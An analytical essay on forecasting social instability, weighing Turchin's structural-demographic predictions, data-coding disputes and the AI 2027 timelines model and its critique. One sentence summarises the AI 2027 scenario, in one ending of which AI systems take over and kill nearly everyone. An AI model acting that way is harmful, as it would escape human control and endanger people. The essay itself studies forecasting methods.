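Turchin's main reply to sceptics is that his forecast went against the trend. Unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and in 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker published a well-known book arguing that violence had declined. Extrapolating the trend would have meant predicting still less unrest. In *A Chronicle of Revolution*, Turchin stresses that he predicted a reversal and the data showed one.

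Turchin's forecast of rising unrest did beat two naive rules. Suppose a country averaged ten riots a year from 1946 to 2010 but had only two in 2010. A "no change" rule predicts two again, and a rule that extends the decline predicts fewer than two. But a "return to the average" rule predicts a rise towards ten, without any data on wages, elites or debt. Unrest in 2010 was close to the lowest it could go in both the United States and Britain, so this rule would also have predicted a rise in both countries.

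Anyone applying the rule in 1985, 1995 or 2005 would have wrongly predicted a rise in American unrest, which stayed low from the 1970s to 2010. The structural drivers share this weakness. Turchin told VICE that living standards and elite competition had been moving in the wrong direction since roughly 1980. By that account, pressure grew for thirty years while unrest stayed low. The theory allows for a delay between pressure and unrest but doesn't specify its length.

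By Turchin's account, American unrest had already reached the levels of the late 1960s, well above the long-run average. A rule that unrest returns to its average would have predicted a smaller rise. But Turchin hadn't forecast a size either, so the size of the rise isn't evidence for either method.

Davies makes a less formal version of the objection, arguing that a newspaper reader in early 2010 could have guessed at trouble ahead because the United States was already suffering from the 2008 financial crisis and deepening polarization. That may be true, but many newspaper readers guessed otherwise.

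### Newspapers as instruments

The archive's researchers count events from press reports, which they acknowledge introduces biases. A reader of Turchin's June 2020 post questioned the flat line around 2003, the year of huge marches against the Iraq war, and asked whether a few enormous protests counted for less than many small ones. Turchin replied with a link to the archive. The reader had a point, because a count of events gives a march of a million people the same weight as a rally of a hundred.

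Phones and social media also made small protests much easier for reporters to find in the 2010s, which would raise the counts even if the number of protests had not changed. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with Turchin's own database and found the same broad trends, but the comparison stops in 2010, when a change in coverage would begin to matter. Both datasets also draw on the *New York Times*, so the same error could affect both.

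Coverage probably can't explain the whole rise, because the counts were still low in 2005, when searching newspapers had already become far easier. But it could easily explain part of the tenfold increase, and nobody has estimated how much.

### One success or five?

The rise in unrest across all five countries amounts to fewer than five confirmations of the theory. Turchin and Korotayev themselves insist that the general theory needs a model built for each country, and no such model existed for France, Italy or Spain. They found that unrest had risen in those three countries but did not measure whether stress had risen too.

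The letter also predicted instability in western Europe, which did become less stable. But in 2010 the only worked-out model was of the United States, so the European part of the forecast came true without a calculation behind it. This suggests that something other than the calculation may explain the forecast's success.

The rise in unrest may well have had a common cause. The financial crisis, the budget cuts that followed, the spread of smartphones and the example of the Arab Spring all reached the five countries at about the same time. Korotayev had already co-written research on the "global echo" of the Arab Spring. PSI leaves out foreign influences like this one, so if they drove the rise, the forecast got the direction right even though the model omitted the main cause.

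Turchin and Korotayev are right that counting years is a poor way to forecast unrest, at least outside the United States. British unrest had last peaked in the early 1980s, so a 50-year count would have put the next peak in the 2030s, but unrest rose about twenty years earlier. In the United States, however, the 50-year cycle can account for both modern waves of unrest, while PSI can account for only one, because the spike of the late 1960s came before the structural drivers began to worsen.

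Turchin and Korotayev concede that the modern world is "thickly interconnected" and that their cases are not truly independent. Partly for this reason, they treat retrodiction as the main test of the theory and the 2010 forecast as a supplement. They cite about twenty detailed historical studies in which researchers found the predicted pattern. Those studies are weaker evidence if the researchers had wide freedom to choose cases and measures.

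### How far one success should move belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to put the pieces together. In odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(rise | theory true) / P(rise | theory false)

The last term, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the rise was under the theory than under its rivals. The following numbers are illustrative.

A reader in 2010 might have given the theory a 30% chance of being true for modern democracies, or odds of 0.43. If it is true, the chance of a clear rise in unrest by 2020 is perhaps 80%. If it is false, the chance might still be 50%, since unrest was near its lowest level and a financial crisis had just struck. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so observing the rise increases the odds to 0.69 and the reader's probability from 30% to 41%.

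The result depends mostly on how likely the rise in unrest was if the theory is false. If that probability were 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 8 and belief in the theory would increase to 77%. Turchin and his critics disagree mainly about this probability. He stresses how unexpected the reversal was, while they think it was likely anyway.

If we treat the five countries as independent, we multiply the odds by 1.6 five times, which raises belief from 30% to 82%. If a single shock moved all five, they count as one observation and belief rises only to 41%. If they count as about two observations, it rises to 52%.

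Loose standards of success make a successful forecast weaker evidence for the theory behind it. When a forecaster can choose the measure afterwards, success becomes more likely whether or not the theory is true. If the chance of success is 90% when the theory is true and 70% when it is false, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and belief in the theory rises only to 36%.

A gain of five to ten percentage points seems about right. The forecast deserves some weight because Turchin published it at a real risk of being wrong, but it deserves less than headlines gave it in 2020. For example, *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem* (Chan, 2020) reported that Turchin had said widespread unrest would sweep the country in 2020, a more precise claim than the one in the letter.

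### The 2017 thresholds

Turchin later proposed a much better test of structural-demographic theory (SDT). In January 2017, after an economist suggested using an existing measure, Turchin predicted in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* that over five years the United States would have more than 100 fatal events of political violence and more than five deaths per million people. If violence did not exceed these levels by 2025, Turchin wrote, "then SDT is wrong".

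Doctors now save many gunshot victims who would have died a century ago, which lowers the death count. The death rate is also unstable, because a single attack on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing can cause a spike. Turchin knew about both problems when he set the two thresholds.

Nine years later, *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* (Turchin, 2026) reported that the latest five-year period had "just exceeded 100 events" and that the prediction had come true. The post doesn't mention the threshold for deaths.

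Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, which Turchin's own team maintains, lists 91 events and 325 deaths for 2021 to 2024, or about one death per million people. The forecast of five per million, which would be nearly 1,700 deaths, was too high by a factor of about five. To reach that total in the five years from 2020 to 2024, the year 2020 alone would have needed about 1,350 deaths. The team describes the list as unfinished, so the count may grow, but the missing events would have to be far deadlier than those already listed to reach the forecast.

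The forecast succeeded only narrowly on the number of events, and many of those events are an unexpected kind of violence. Of the 91 events, 79 are classed as "terrorism", which in this database includes attempts to kill many people at a school or business, or members of society as a whole. Eight are labeled "work", including shootings in Louisville and Half Moon Bay. Twenty-three came from a database of mass killings. Only four are riots and two are lynchings. One racist attack in Jacksonville in August 2023 seems to appear twice, which matters because the total is so close to the threshold.

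The kinds of events included affect whether the count tests the theory at all. When a reader asked in 2017 why the figures didn't match the homicide rate, Turchin replied that crime between individuals and group-based political violence have completely different causes. In the 2026 post, he observes that individuals started most of the recent events. Mass shootings and political assassinations may both be symptoms of the same social strain, but that claim needs an argument, because PSI is supposed to measure the potential for mobilizing masses and elites.

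The threshold was also easier to reach than it seemed. Another reader estimated in January 2017 that there were already about 70 rampage shootings every five years. An increase of less than 50% in shootings would have pushed the five-year count past 100, even without any riots.

Under Turchin's own rule, exceeding one threshold and missing the other means the theory failed. A more lenient reading is that the theory correctly predicted the direction of change but was badly wrong about its severity. Turchin had expected the 2020s to be worse than the years around 1970 and perhaps as bad as the 1920s.

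### American unrest since 2020

Other sources also report a rise in political violence. Just Security cites University of Maryland researchers who counted 34.5% more terrorism and targeted violence in the first eight months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but it adds that estimates vary a lot with source and method. ASIS International reports a count of roughly 150 politically motivated attacks in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and says political violence was at its highest level since the 1970s. Princeton SPIA (2026) describes 2025 as a year of serious escalation, with high-profile assassinations and a surge in threats against officials.

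The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* uses Turchin's database to report seven assassinations in the five years from 2020 to 2024, more than at the peak of the 1960s and half as many as in the late 1860s. With numbers this small, two or three cases can change the ranking. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* finds that current political violence is far below the levels of America's worst periods, though the trends resemble the start of those periods.

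The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S.* (2026) shows non-political homicides falling for several years while political threats and attacks remain high. If a general wave of violence had caused the increase in political violence, non-political homicides should have risen too. The divergence fits Turchin's view that political violence has its own causes, but it doesn't show that wages, elites and debt are among them.

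### After the crisis begins

Turchin claims less about how crises end. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Turchin described the slide into crisis as inevitable once the pressures have built up, but called the outcomes "quite variable". In an extension of the earthquake analogy, what happens after the rupture depends on accidents and the decisions of a few leaders, and small differences can grow into very large ones. In the 2017 post, Turchin showed that the number of deaths in American political violence roughly follows a power law, in which huge events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* (Turchin, 2026) argues more generally that mathematical chaos, an extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a society.

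The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the finding by Hoyer and colleagues that the consequences of past crises vary widely. It also makes the theory harder to test from now on, because opposite outcomes can fit it. In *A Chronicle of Revolution*, Turchin recalls describing America around 2022 as in a "revolutionary situation", which could lead to a full revolution or end quietly if the governing elites acted with skill.

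*Multipath Forecasting* (Turchin et al., 2018) proposed a way to make such claims testable. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting points and report the spread of results, and the paper suggested doing the same for societies. Researchers would analyse past crises to see which conditions led to which outcomes, build these findings into simulations, and then check the simulations on a separate set of past societies. The simulations would produce scenarios with probabilities, which others could score once enough crises had ended.

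In *Multipath Forecasting*, Turchin (2021) built a prototype model of the United States, set its parameters using American history from about 1800 to 2000, and ran it forward from 2020. According to Davies's summary of the main result as it appears in Turchin's book *End Times*, violence grows through the 2020s until it turns radicals into moderates, the country calms down for about forty years, and violence erupts again around 2070. In the model, only reforms that stop wealth flowing from the poor to the rich break the pattern.

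The prototype brings back the 50-year cycle, which Turchin and Korotayev had set aside in their assessment a year earlier, and bases its forecast on a mechanism of radicals and moderates. The prototype and the PSI model give different forecasts for the 2030s. If PSI alone matters, unrest should continue until wages, elite numbers or public finances improve. In the prototype's main run, unrest dies down even without those improvements because people tire of it. Events in the 2030s can therefore be used to test which model is right, without waiting until 2070.

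### A rival forecast

*Using AI to model future societal instability*, published by Zeng, Blank and Schroeder in January 2025, presents a forecast that competes directly with Turchin's. They expect ageing to cause instability because, as the share of people aged 15 to 64 shrinks, governments collect less tax while pensions and health care cost more. They compare the United States, Sweden, India and China, using World Bank population projections to 2050 and international data on public revenue and spending.

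China's working-age share of the population peaked in 2010 and is projected to fall by about 15 percentage points by 2050, compared with about two points in Sweden and India and at most four in the United States. The forecast for 2029 to 2050 is a fiscal crisis in China and a need for higher taxes in India. Sweden would remain stable, and so would the United States if it finds the political will to cope with rising costs. The United States has more room to borrow because foreign investors want dollars.

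Zeng and colleagues reject Turchin's emphasis on surplus elites, arguing that groups with high status and low pay have long existed without destabilizing politics. They also see Donald Trump's presidency and European populism as a gradual political shift rather than a crisis. The two forecasts are therefore hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues use "instability" to mean political tension or a major change of direction, and they could count a decade as stable even if Turchin scores it as a crisis.

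They extend each country's ratio of revenue to spending in a straight line from only three recent years, and the resulting lines are nearly flat. The Chinese crisis doesn't appear in this projection. They infer it from the population figures, which is sensible, but they don't calculate when the budget would fail or how badly.

The AI part of the paper doesn't test the forecast either. Zeng and colleagues gave their data to the chatbot Claude in December 2023 and asked for predictions to 2050, which they describe as overlapping with their own. Since Claude used the same data, agreement would be weak evidence for the forecast, and the predictions don't quite agree. For China, Claude predicted that revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP and spending from 35% to 31%, which would narrow the deficit slightly, whereas a fiscal crisis would require it to widen.

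### Observations that would separate the rivals

Another rise in American unrest would settle almost nothing, because several explanations allow for it. Their predictions come apart elsewhere.

| Explanation | United States in the 2030s | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Structural pressure (PSI) | Unrest continues until the drivers improve | Unrest rises where PSI is high and not where it is low |
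| 50-year cycle | Unrest fades even if the drivers stay bad | Peaks depend on the date of each country's last one |
| Common shock | Unrest rises and falls with other countries | Countries move together whatever their PSI |
| Ageing and public budgets (Zeng and colleagues) | Mostly stable | Trouble in China, where budgets fail; Sweden stable |

Low-stress countries would be especially informative, and Switzerland and Austria may be examples. A reader of Turchin's blog wrote that wages there had not fallen behind productivity as they had in America. Turchin thought this was probably right but wanted to see the data. If PSI was low in both countries and protest still rose tenfold after 2010, a common shock would be the better explanation. If PSI was low and both countries stayed calm, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the theory. Most of the data needed to check this exist.

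Unrest in China could show whether surplus elites or ageing better explains instability. China's share of university graduates is rising steeply, so Turchin's theory also implies danger there, as Zeng and colleagues point out. Unrest led by graduates without suitable jobs, while pensions are still being paid, would support Turchin's theory, whereas unrest that followed cuts to pensions and health care would support Zeng and colleagues' ageing explanation. They cite a projection that China's basic pension fund will go into deficit by 2028 and run out by 2035.

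Zeng and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments, in which researchers receive the same historical data and register their predictions before the outcomes are known. Turchin's team is building models for twelve more present-day countries and plans to publish a forecast from each. Those forecasts could be a far better test than the 2010 letter if the team publishes the equations, outcome measures and thresholds with them and includes some countries where it expects calm.

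## How much freedom the modeller has in choosing variables, cycles and cases

Turchin and Korotayev picked the outcome measures for the 2010 forecast when the decade was nearly over. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have picked the same ones in 2010. Most models of past events raise the same doubt, because the modeller has usually seen the data before deciding how to analyse them. Modeller's freedom is the researcher's ability, after seeing the data, to choose which variables to use, how to smooth them, which period and societies to cover, and what counts as the outcome.

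A few choices can produce many models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether falling wages lead to unrest in one country. The researcher can use real or relative wages, yearly figures or ten-year averages, and a starting date of 1800 or 1850. Unrest can be measured in events or deaths, with or without mass shootings, and can follow wages by ten or twenty years. Six choices with two options each give 2⁶ = 64 models. If wages have no effect on unrest and each model has a 5% chance of fitting by luck, about three of the 64 will fit on average. If the models were independent, the chance that at least one fits would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. The true figure is lower because the models share most of their data, but even 15 independent tries would give a 54% chance.

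A researcher can overstate the evidence without running all 64 models or intending to mislead anyone. They might switch to ten-year averages because the yearly figures look noisy, then start in 1850 because the earlier records look unreliable. They have now run three models, with a decent reason for each step. But if different data would have led them to take different steps, the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

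### Which indicators count

In 2019 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to find out whether Turchin had picked the indicators that suited him. Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex examines *Ages of Discord*, in which Turchin argues that American well-being follows a cycle of about 150 years, with high points around 1820 and 1960 and a low point around 1900. Turchin's long data series include average height, life expectancy, the relative wage, women's age at first marriage, Yale tuition relative to a factory worker's income, and polarization in Congress. He put his indicators on one scale, flipped some so that higher always meant better, and averaged them.

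Alexander compared several of Turchin's series with independent sources and found that they broadly agreed. He then looked for long series that Turchin had left out. Mortality improvements and the dollar-pound exchange rate didn't follow the cycle. Treasury bonds more or less followed it until 1980, and homicide rates, with their long decline removed, did so until recently. Alexander could think of an excuse for each failure, but he realized he would have dismissed height or age at marriage just as readily before Turchin gave reasons for including them. He concluded that he couldn't tell which indicators ought to follow the cycle, and gave up on the check.

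Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory had settled the choice of variables beforehand. Its four main variables are falling living standards, elite overproduction, the strength of the state, and instability, and Turchin looks for proxies that closely track them. Other variables, such as homicide, respond to the main ones but also to much else, and many more fall outside the theory. Turchin had never looked at Treasury bonds, and he pointed out that anyone who searches thousands of series will find meaningless correlations.

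This answers the charge of trawling well, but is weaker on the choice of proxies. Structural-demographic theory requires a measure of competition among elites, but it doesn't determine whether that should be Yale tuition or, say, the number of law graduates. Turchin also uses as a proxy the share of medical graduates who find a hospital training post, which he reads as a sign of too many would-be doctors. Alexander objects that America is short of doctors, and that training posts are scarce because hospitals won't create them without government money.

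Homicide shows how much freedom the modeller still has in interpreting a variable. Turchin expects growing pressure to push up the murder rate, but American homicide fell in the 1990s while, by his measures, pressure was still growing. He suggests that the fall may be due to a quadrupling of the number of people in prison. He may well be right, but a rise in murders would have counted in the theory's favour, so the fall should count against it at least a little.

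Adjusting a series can also create a cycle. As Alexander reads the graph, Turchin's life expectancy series is the raw figure minus a steady upward trend. American life expectancy rose fastest in the first half of the 20th century and more slowly before and after. Subtracting a straight line from such a curve leaves a dip around 1900 and a hump around mid-century, even if life expectancy rose throughout. The height series appears to be raw data, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

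A fairer check than Alexander's would be to explain the theory to people who don't know the American data, ask them to list proxies, and see how many of those proxies follow the cycle.

### One and a half cycles and a missing peak

Even if every indicator is sound, the American record covers only one and a half of the long cycles. Alexander points out that the case for a cycle rests on one coincidence, that the three turning points came about 70 years apart. A simpler reading is that life was unusually good around 1820, unusually bad around 1890 and unusually good again around 1960. The economist Thomas Piketty explains much of this without a cycle. He argues that inequality tends to grow by itself, and that the Depression and the world wars interrupted it.

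Turchin accepts the count of one and a half cycles but says he didn't infer the cycle from it. He and Sergey Nefedov had developed the theory on farming societies and listed its predictions in *Secular Cycles* (2009). *Ages of Discord* then tested those predictions on a new case, the United States from 1780 to 2010. Turchin calls this an out-of-sample prediction.

Turchin changed his theory when he applied it to the United States. The cycle in *Secular Cycles* lasts two to three centuries and depends on shortages of land and food, while the American cycle is about half as long and depends on the labour market. Two chapters of *Ages of Discord* extend the theory to industrial societies and refine its predictions for the United States. Turchin had been collecting American data since about 2006, so he already knew a good deal about what the data showed when he made these changes. The American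 case is therefore a retrodiction from a partly adjusted theory. It still deserves some credit, because the main variables came from the earlier work and Turchin could have found that they moved in unrelated ways.

The shorter, 50-year cycle of violence is missing a peak around 1820. The Revolution counts as a peak in the 1770s and the next came around 1870, so there should have been another between them. Turchin acknowledges this and says that 1820 was the best part of the long cycle, when people were too prosperous and patriotic to fight. Alexander adds that the same reasoning would explain why the 1870 peak, which includes the Civil War, was so severe.

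Turchin's explanation for the missing 1820 peak fits his model, in which radical ideas spread more slowly when pressure is low. However, he offered it after the peak had failed to appear, and it makes the cycle harder to refute, because a peak in 1820 would have supported the 50-year cycle and the lack of one is taken to support the long cycle. The explanation also does not easily account for the 1970 peak, which came on schedule only ten years after the long cycle's other high point.

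The Great Depression also seems not to fit Turchin's cycle, since it falls in a period when his indicators were improving. He argues that people misremember the 1930s and that the depression of the 1890s was worse. In his database, 32 deadly labour disputes killed 140 people in the 1890s, compared with 20 disputes and 55 deaths in the 1930s. These counts support him, but the ranking depends on the choice of measure, and unemployment was higher in the 1930s.

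Davies complains about a similar looseness in *End Times*. Turchin argues that stagnant wages and surplus graduates make America ripe for revolution, then adds that a revolution also needs many radicals and well-organized masses, and that America has neither. These conditions would have made the theory more precise if he had stated them and how to measure them in advance, but because he added them after the prediction, they mostly protect it from being proved wrong.

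Davies's main criticism is that the conclusions of *End Times* are banal. Despite its databases and models, its advice is to redistribute some wealth or expect violence, which a reader of Piketty could have worked out. Davies also found that the book never properly explains its model, and a reviewer for Resilience had the same difficulty. Goldstone argues in *A book review essay* that the book oversimplified to reach a wide audience, which led reviewers to dismiss it superficially. The equations had been in print since 2013, so the complaint about the unexplained model applies to the book and not to the research. An obvious forecast can still be correct, but *End Times* doesn't test whether its model forecasts better than an informed reader without it.

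### People, particles and Roman senators

The historian Bret Devereaux objects to the search for general laws of history because people aren't interchangeable and, he argues, their differences don't cancel out. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), he contrasts history with the physics of gases. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the gas as a whole is predictable because its molecules are interchangeable and the randomness cancels out across billions of them.

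His example is Temujin, who became Chinggis Khan. The horses, weapons and political divisions that made a steppe empire possible had existed for about two thousand years, but nobody had united the entire steppe. Temujin's closest rival, Jamukha, was committed to the old social hierarchy and would not have promoted men on merit, as Temujin did. If Temujin had died as a boy, there might never have been another like him. Yet gunpowder and the Black Death seem to have travelled west along the routes his conquests opened.

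The plague makes this a particular problem for Turchin, because it killed a large part of the population of England and France, two of the countries whose cycles he and Nefedov studied. If it arrived because of one man's career, the timing of those cycles was partly accidental.

The objection is weaker against more modest claims. Life insurers can predict roughly how many customers will die next year, though no two customers are alike, because one death rarely causes thousands more. Strikes and riots might be predictable in the same way, and a theory of pressure only needs unrest to be more common when pressure is high. Wars and conquests are much less likely to be, because one person's decision can affect a continent. Turchin leaves triggers to chance and has at times rejected the comparison with psychohistory, the science of mass prediction in Isaac Asimov's novels. But Devereaux quotes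 *Secular Cycles* on the search for "general laws", and such laws would have to hold even when someone like Temujin changes the course of events.

Devereaux's second objection, about evidence, is harder to answer. He studies Rome, probably the best documented ancient society, and doubts that anyone can measure elite overproduction there. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy run from about five million to three or four times that. Historians have a single figure for the size of the equestrian order, the top census class. It refers to 225 BC, and Polybius, who reported it some eighty years later, may have miscalculated it. Historians know the minimum wealth for a senator but not the average, and they don't know how many families were rich enough for the Senate but stayed out of it.

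Errors this large would make the stress index unreliable. Because the index squares the ratio of elites to population, threefold uncertainty about population alone produces ninefold uncertainty in the index. Devereaux suspects that researchers who expect to find too many elites will fill gaps in the evidence to match that expectation.

Turchin unintentionally gives an example that supports this worry. Alexander had illustrated an earlier review with a graph of Chinese population from a 1978 atlas. Turchin objected that the atlas is out of date and smooths away many of the cycles, and showed another series in which they stand out. He may be right that his series is better, but whether the reader sees cycles still depends on the choice of source.

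### When a blank entry counts as a "no"

A dispute over religion shows how a single coding decision can determine a result. Some scholars think that belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another, helped societies grow large by making strangers trustworthy. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues studied this belief in 414 societies over the past 10,000 years, using Seshat, a historical databank that Turchin helped to found. They concluded that the belief appeared only after societies had become large.

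Bret Beheim and colleagues found that 61% of the entries on moralizing gods were missing. Most of the gaps were for smaller societies, and the analysis had treated every gap as evidence that the belief was absent. When they left the gaps out, the order reversed, and moralizing gods came before the growth in complexity.

Suppose, for example, that a people always believed in a punishing god but began to write only in the year 800, when their kingdom was already large. The first evidence of the belief would date from 800. A researcher who codes the belief as "absent" in earlier centuries will find that it appeared after the kingdom grew. If the researcher codes it as "unknown" instead, the case can't be used to tell which came first.

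Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They later published a corrected and extended analysis, which again found that moralizing gods had not driven the growth of complex societies. They may be right, but the original result depended on a decision that few readers would have noticed. Critics could find it because the team had made its data public.

CrisisDB, the Seshat project's later database of crises, removes some of this freedom. Much earlier work compared a few famous cases, such as Rome and the Maya, and each author emphasized different features. Hoyer and colleagues instead checked all 168 crises for the same list of consequences, including civil war, epidemics and loss of population. This stops a modeller from choosing a different outcome for each society. The team also concluded from these records that there is no typical crisis, so a writer who wants a historical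 parallel for the present can still find one that ended in almost any way.

Davies jokes that the database's real insight may be that instability is most likely "when politics becomes unstable". Someone still has to decide what counts as a crisis, and the database still lacks societies that came under pressure but stayed calm.

### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

AI forecasters have at least as much freedom as historians, and less data to limit it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems take over programming at a leading AI company in March 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model behind the 2027 date, which doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe.

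The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that gives tasks to both people and AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a person. The method starts from the horizon in early 2025 and estimates when it will be long enough.

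| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Time horizon needed | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | Judgement, from measured values of 2.5, 3.5 and 7 months |
| Shape of growth | Exponential 45–50%; faster 40–45%; slower 10% | Judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |

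Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of these inputs a wide range and ran many simulations. Lifland's range for the required time horizon, for example, was one month to 1,200 years.

In exponential growth, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. In the faster version, which they call superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

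T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

With T = 4.5, this total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. Jurkovic's target is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is about 16. Exponential growth would reach these targets in 45 and 73 months, and superexponential growth in 29 and 37. So by the time the exponential curve reaches tasks of six weeks, the superexponential curve has reached tasks of infinite length. The model then speeds up every curve further, on the assumption that AI will help with AI research.

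The second method starts from a forecast of when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close the gaps between that test and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. The result again depends mostly on judgement. Although the forecasters all used the same structure, their central estimates for these gaps, excluding the one for longer tasks, add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives FutureSearch's overall median as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

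In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model and its code, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon, so a system that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would become a superhuman coder almost as soon as one that could manage 15 minutes. METR has too few data points to justify this shape over others. When titotal fitted two different curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, both matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

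titotal also ran the model backwards. Its superexponential version matched past time horizons poorly, and it implied that AI had been slowing down AI research in 2022, which makes no sense. The curve for RE-Bench scores turned out not to feed into the simulation, which used dates that the forecasters had adjusted by hand. And a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model at all.

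AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) concedes a good deal of this. The implausible history of AI research came from a coding error. AI was meant to be speeding up research by a factor of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06. Correcting this delayed the median date by nine months. All the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, and a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. That nearly doubled the time between the original forecast's publication and the median date, from 28 months to 55. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

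The group kept the superexponential curve and said it should have given it more than 45% weight. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at every task would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. A curve that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The group also expects going from 1,000 years to 2,000 to be easier than going from one minute to two, because long tasks all depend on planning and correcting mistakes and so resemble one another more than short tasks do. It argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable system would be at an earlier and slower point on the curve.

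These arguments make it plausible that growth will speed up eventually, but they are much weaker evidence about when, and the forecast for 2027 depends on the speed-up mattering early. The group accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though it thinks this less likely. As with Turchin's choice of variables, the theory narrows the options, but the choice among those that remain can still change the forecast.

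The two sides also disagree about what a model is for. titotal wants strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone bases decisions on a forecast. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make these decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the exchange, traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and argues that titotal is too strict in places. The AI Futures Project's position is reasonable if the claim is only that 2027 was a serious possibility, which hardly requires a detailed model. A particular median date is a much stronger claim. The project's median moved by more than two years within months of publication, so it needed wider error bars or less emphasis.

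The group admits it never ran the original model backwards before publishing it. With the error fixed, the superexponential version matches the past well, which the group attributes largely to luck. The exponential version now matches the earliest points worse than before.

For the model that replaced this one at the end of 2025, Lifland tried to limit his freedom by estimating how much easier later doublings are than earlier ones before working out what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much progress as the one before, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 0.7. The new model uses a central value of 0.92 throughout, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and progress stayed steady, the time horizon would become infinite after 56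 months with a factor of 0.92, and after 15 months with 0.7.

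## Causes that change over time: the instability model that passed its test and then failed

Lifland had to choose a growth curve before anyone could check it against the years it was meant to forecast. Political scientists who forecast instability are better placed, because each year adds more than a hundred country-years on which to test a model. Their best-known model did very well in such a test but relatively poorly in the years that followed.

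Goldstone and colleagues developed the global instability model for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. They wanted to predict which stable countries would become unstable two years later.

### Four variables and three controls

The most important of the model's four variables is regime type. Goldstone and colleagues sorted governments by how openly a country chooses its leader and how freely people can compete for influence. Full autocracies such as North Korea allow neither open selection nor free competition, full democracies allow both, and partial autocracies and partial democracies fall in between. The researchers also created a separate category for partial democracies with "factionalism", where hostile blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup.

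The other variables are infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The table gives the odds of an onset relative to a comparison case.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 | 14–101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16 |
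| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2–18 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9–15 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | Fewer | 22 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

If a full autocracy had a 0.5% chance of an onset of instability, an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism would have a chance of about 16%. The intervals are wide because onsets are rare. Only 11 happened in countries with four or more neighbours at war.

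Goldstone and colleagues chose these variables after testing many others in many combinations. Income, ethnic diversity, oil exports and inflation added nothing once regime type was in the model. Neural networks did no better than the simple version. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders count low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they identify factionalism, so the model might be using existing violence to predict more violence. Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of unrest to the model to check this, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

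To estimate the odds, they borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare patients with a rare disease to similar people without it. For each onset they picked three controls at random from stable countries in the same region and year. For an African onset in 1969, they would take three African countries that were free of instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and compare all four countries as they were in 1967. They had usable data for 117 onsets, and therefore 351 controls. The model classified 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls correctly, hence the claim of over 80% accuracy.

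### From matched cases to the whole world

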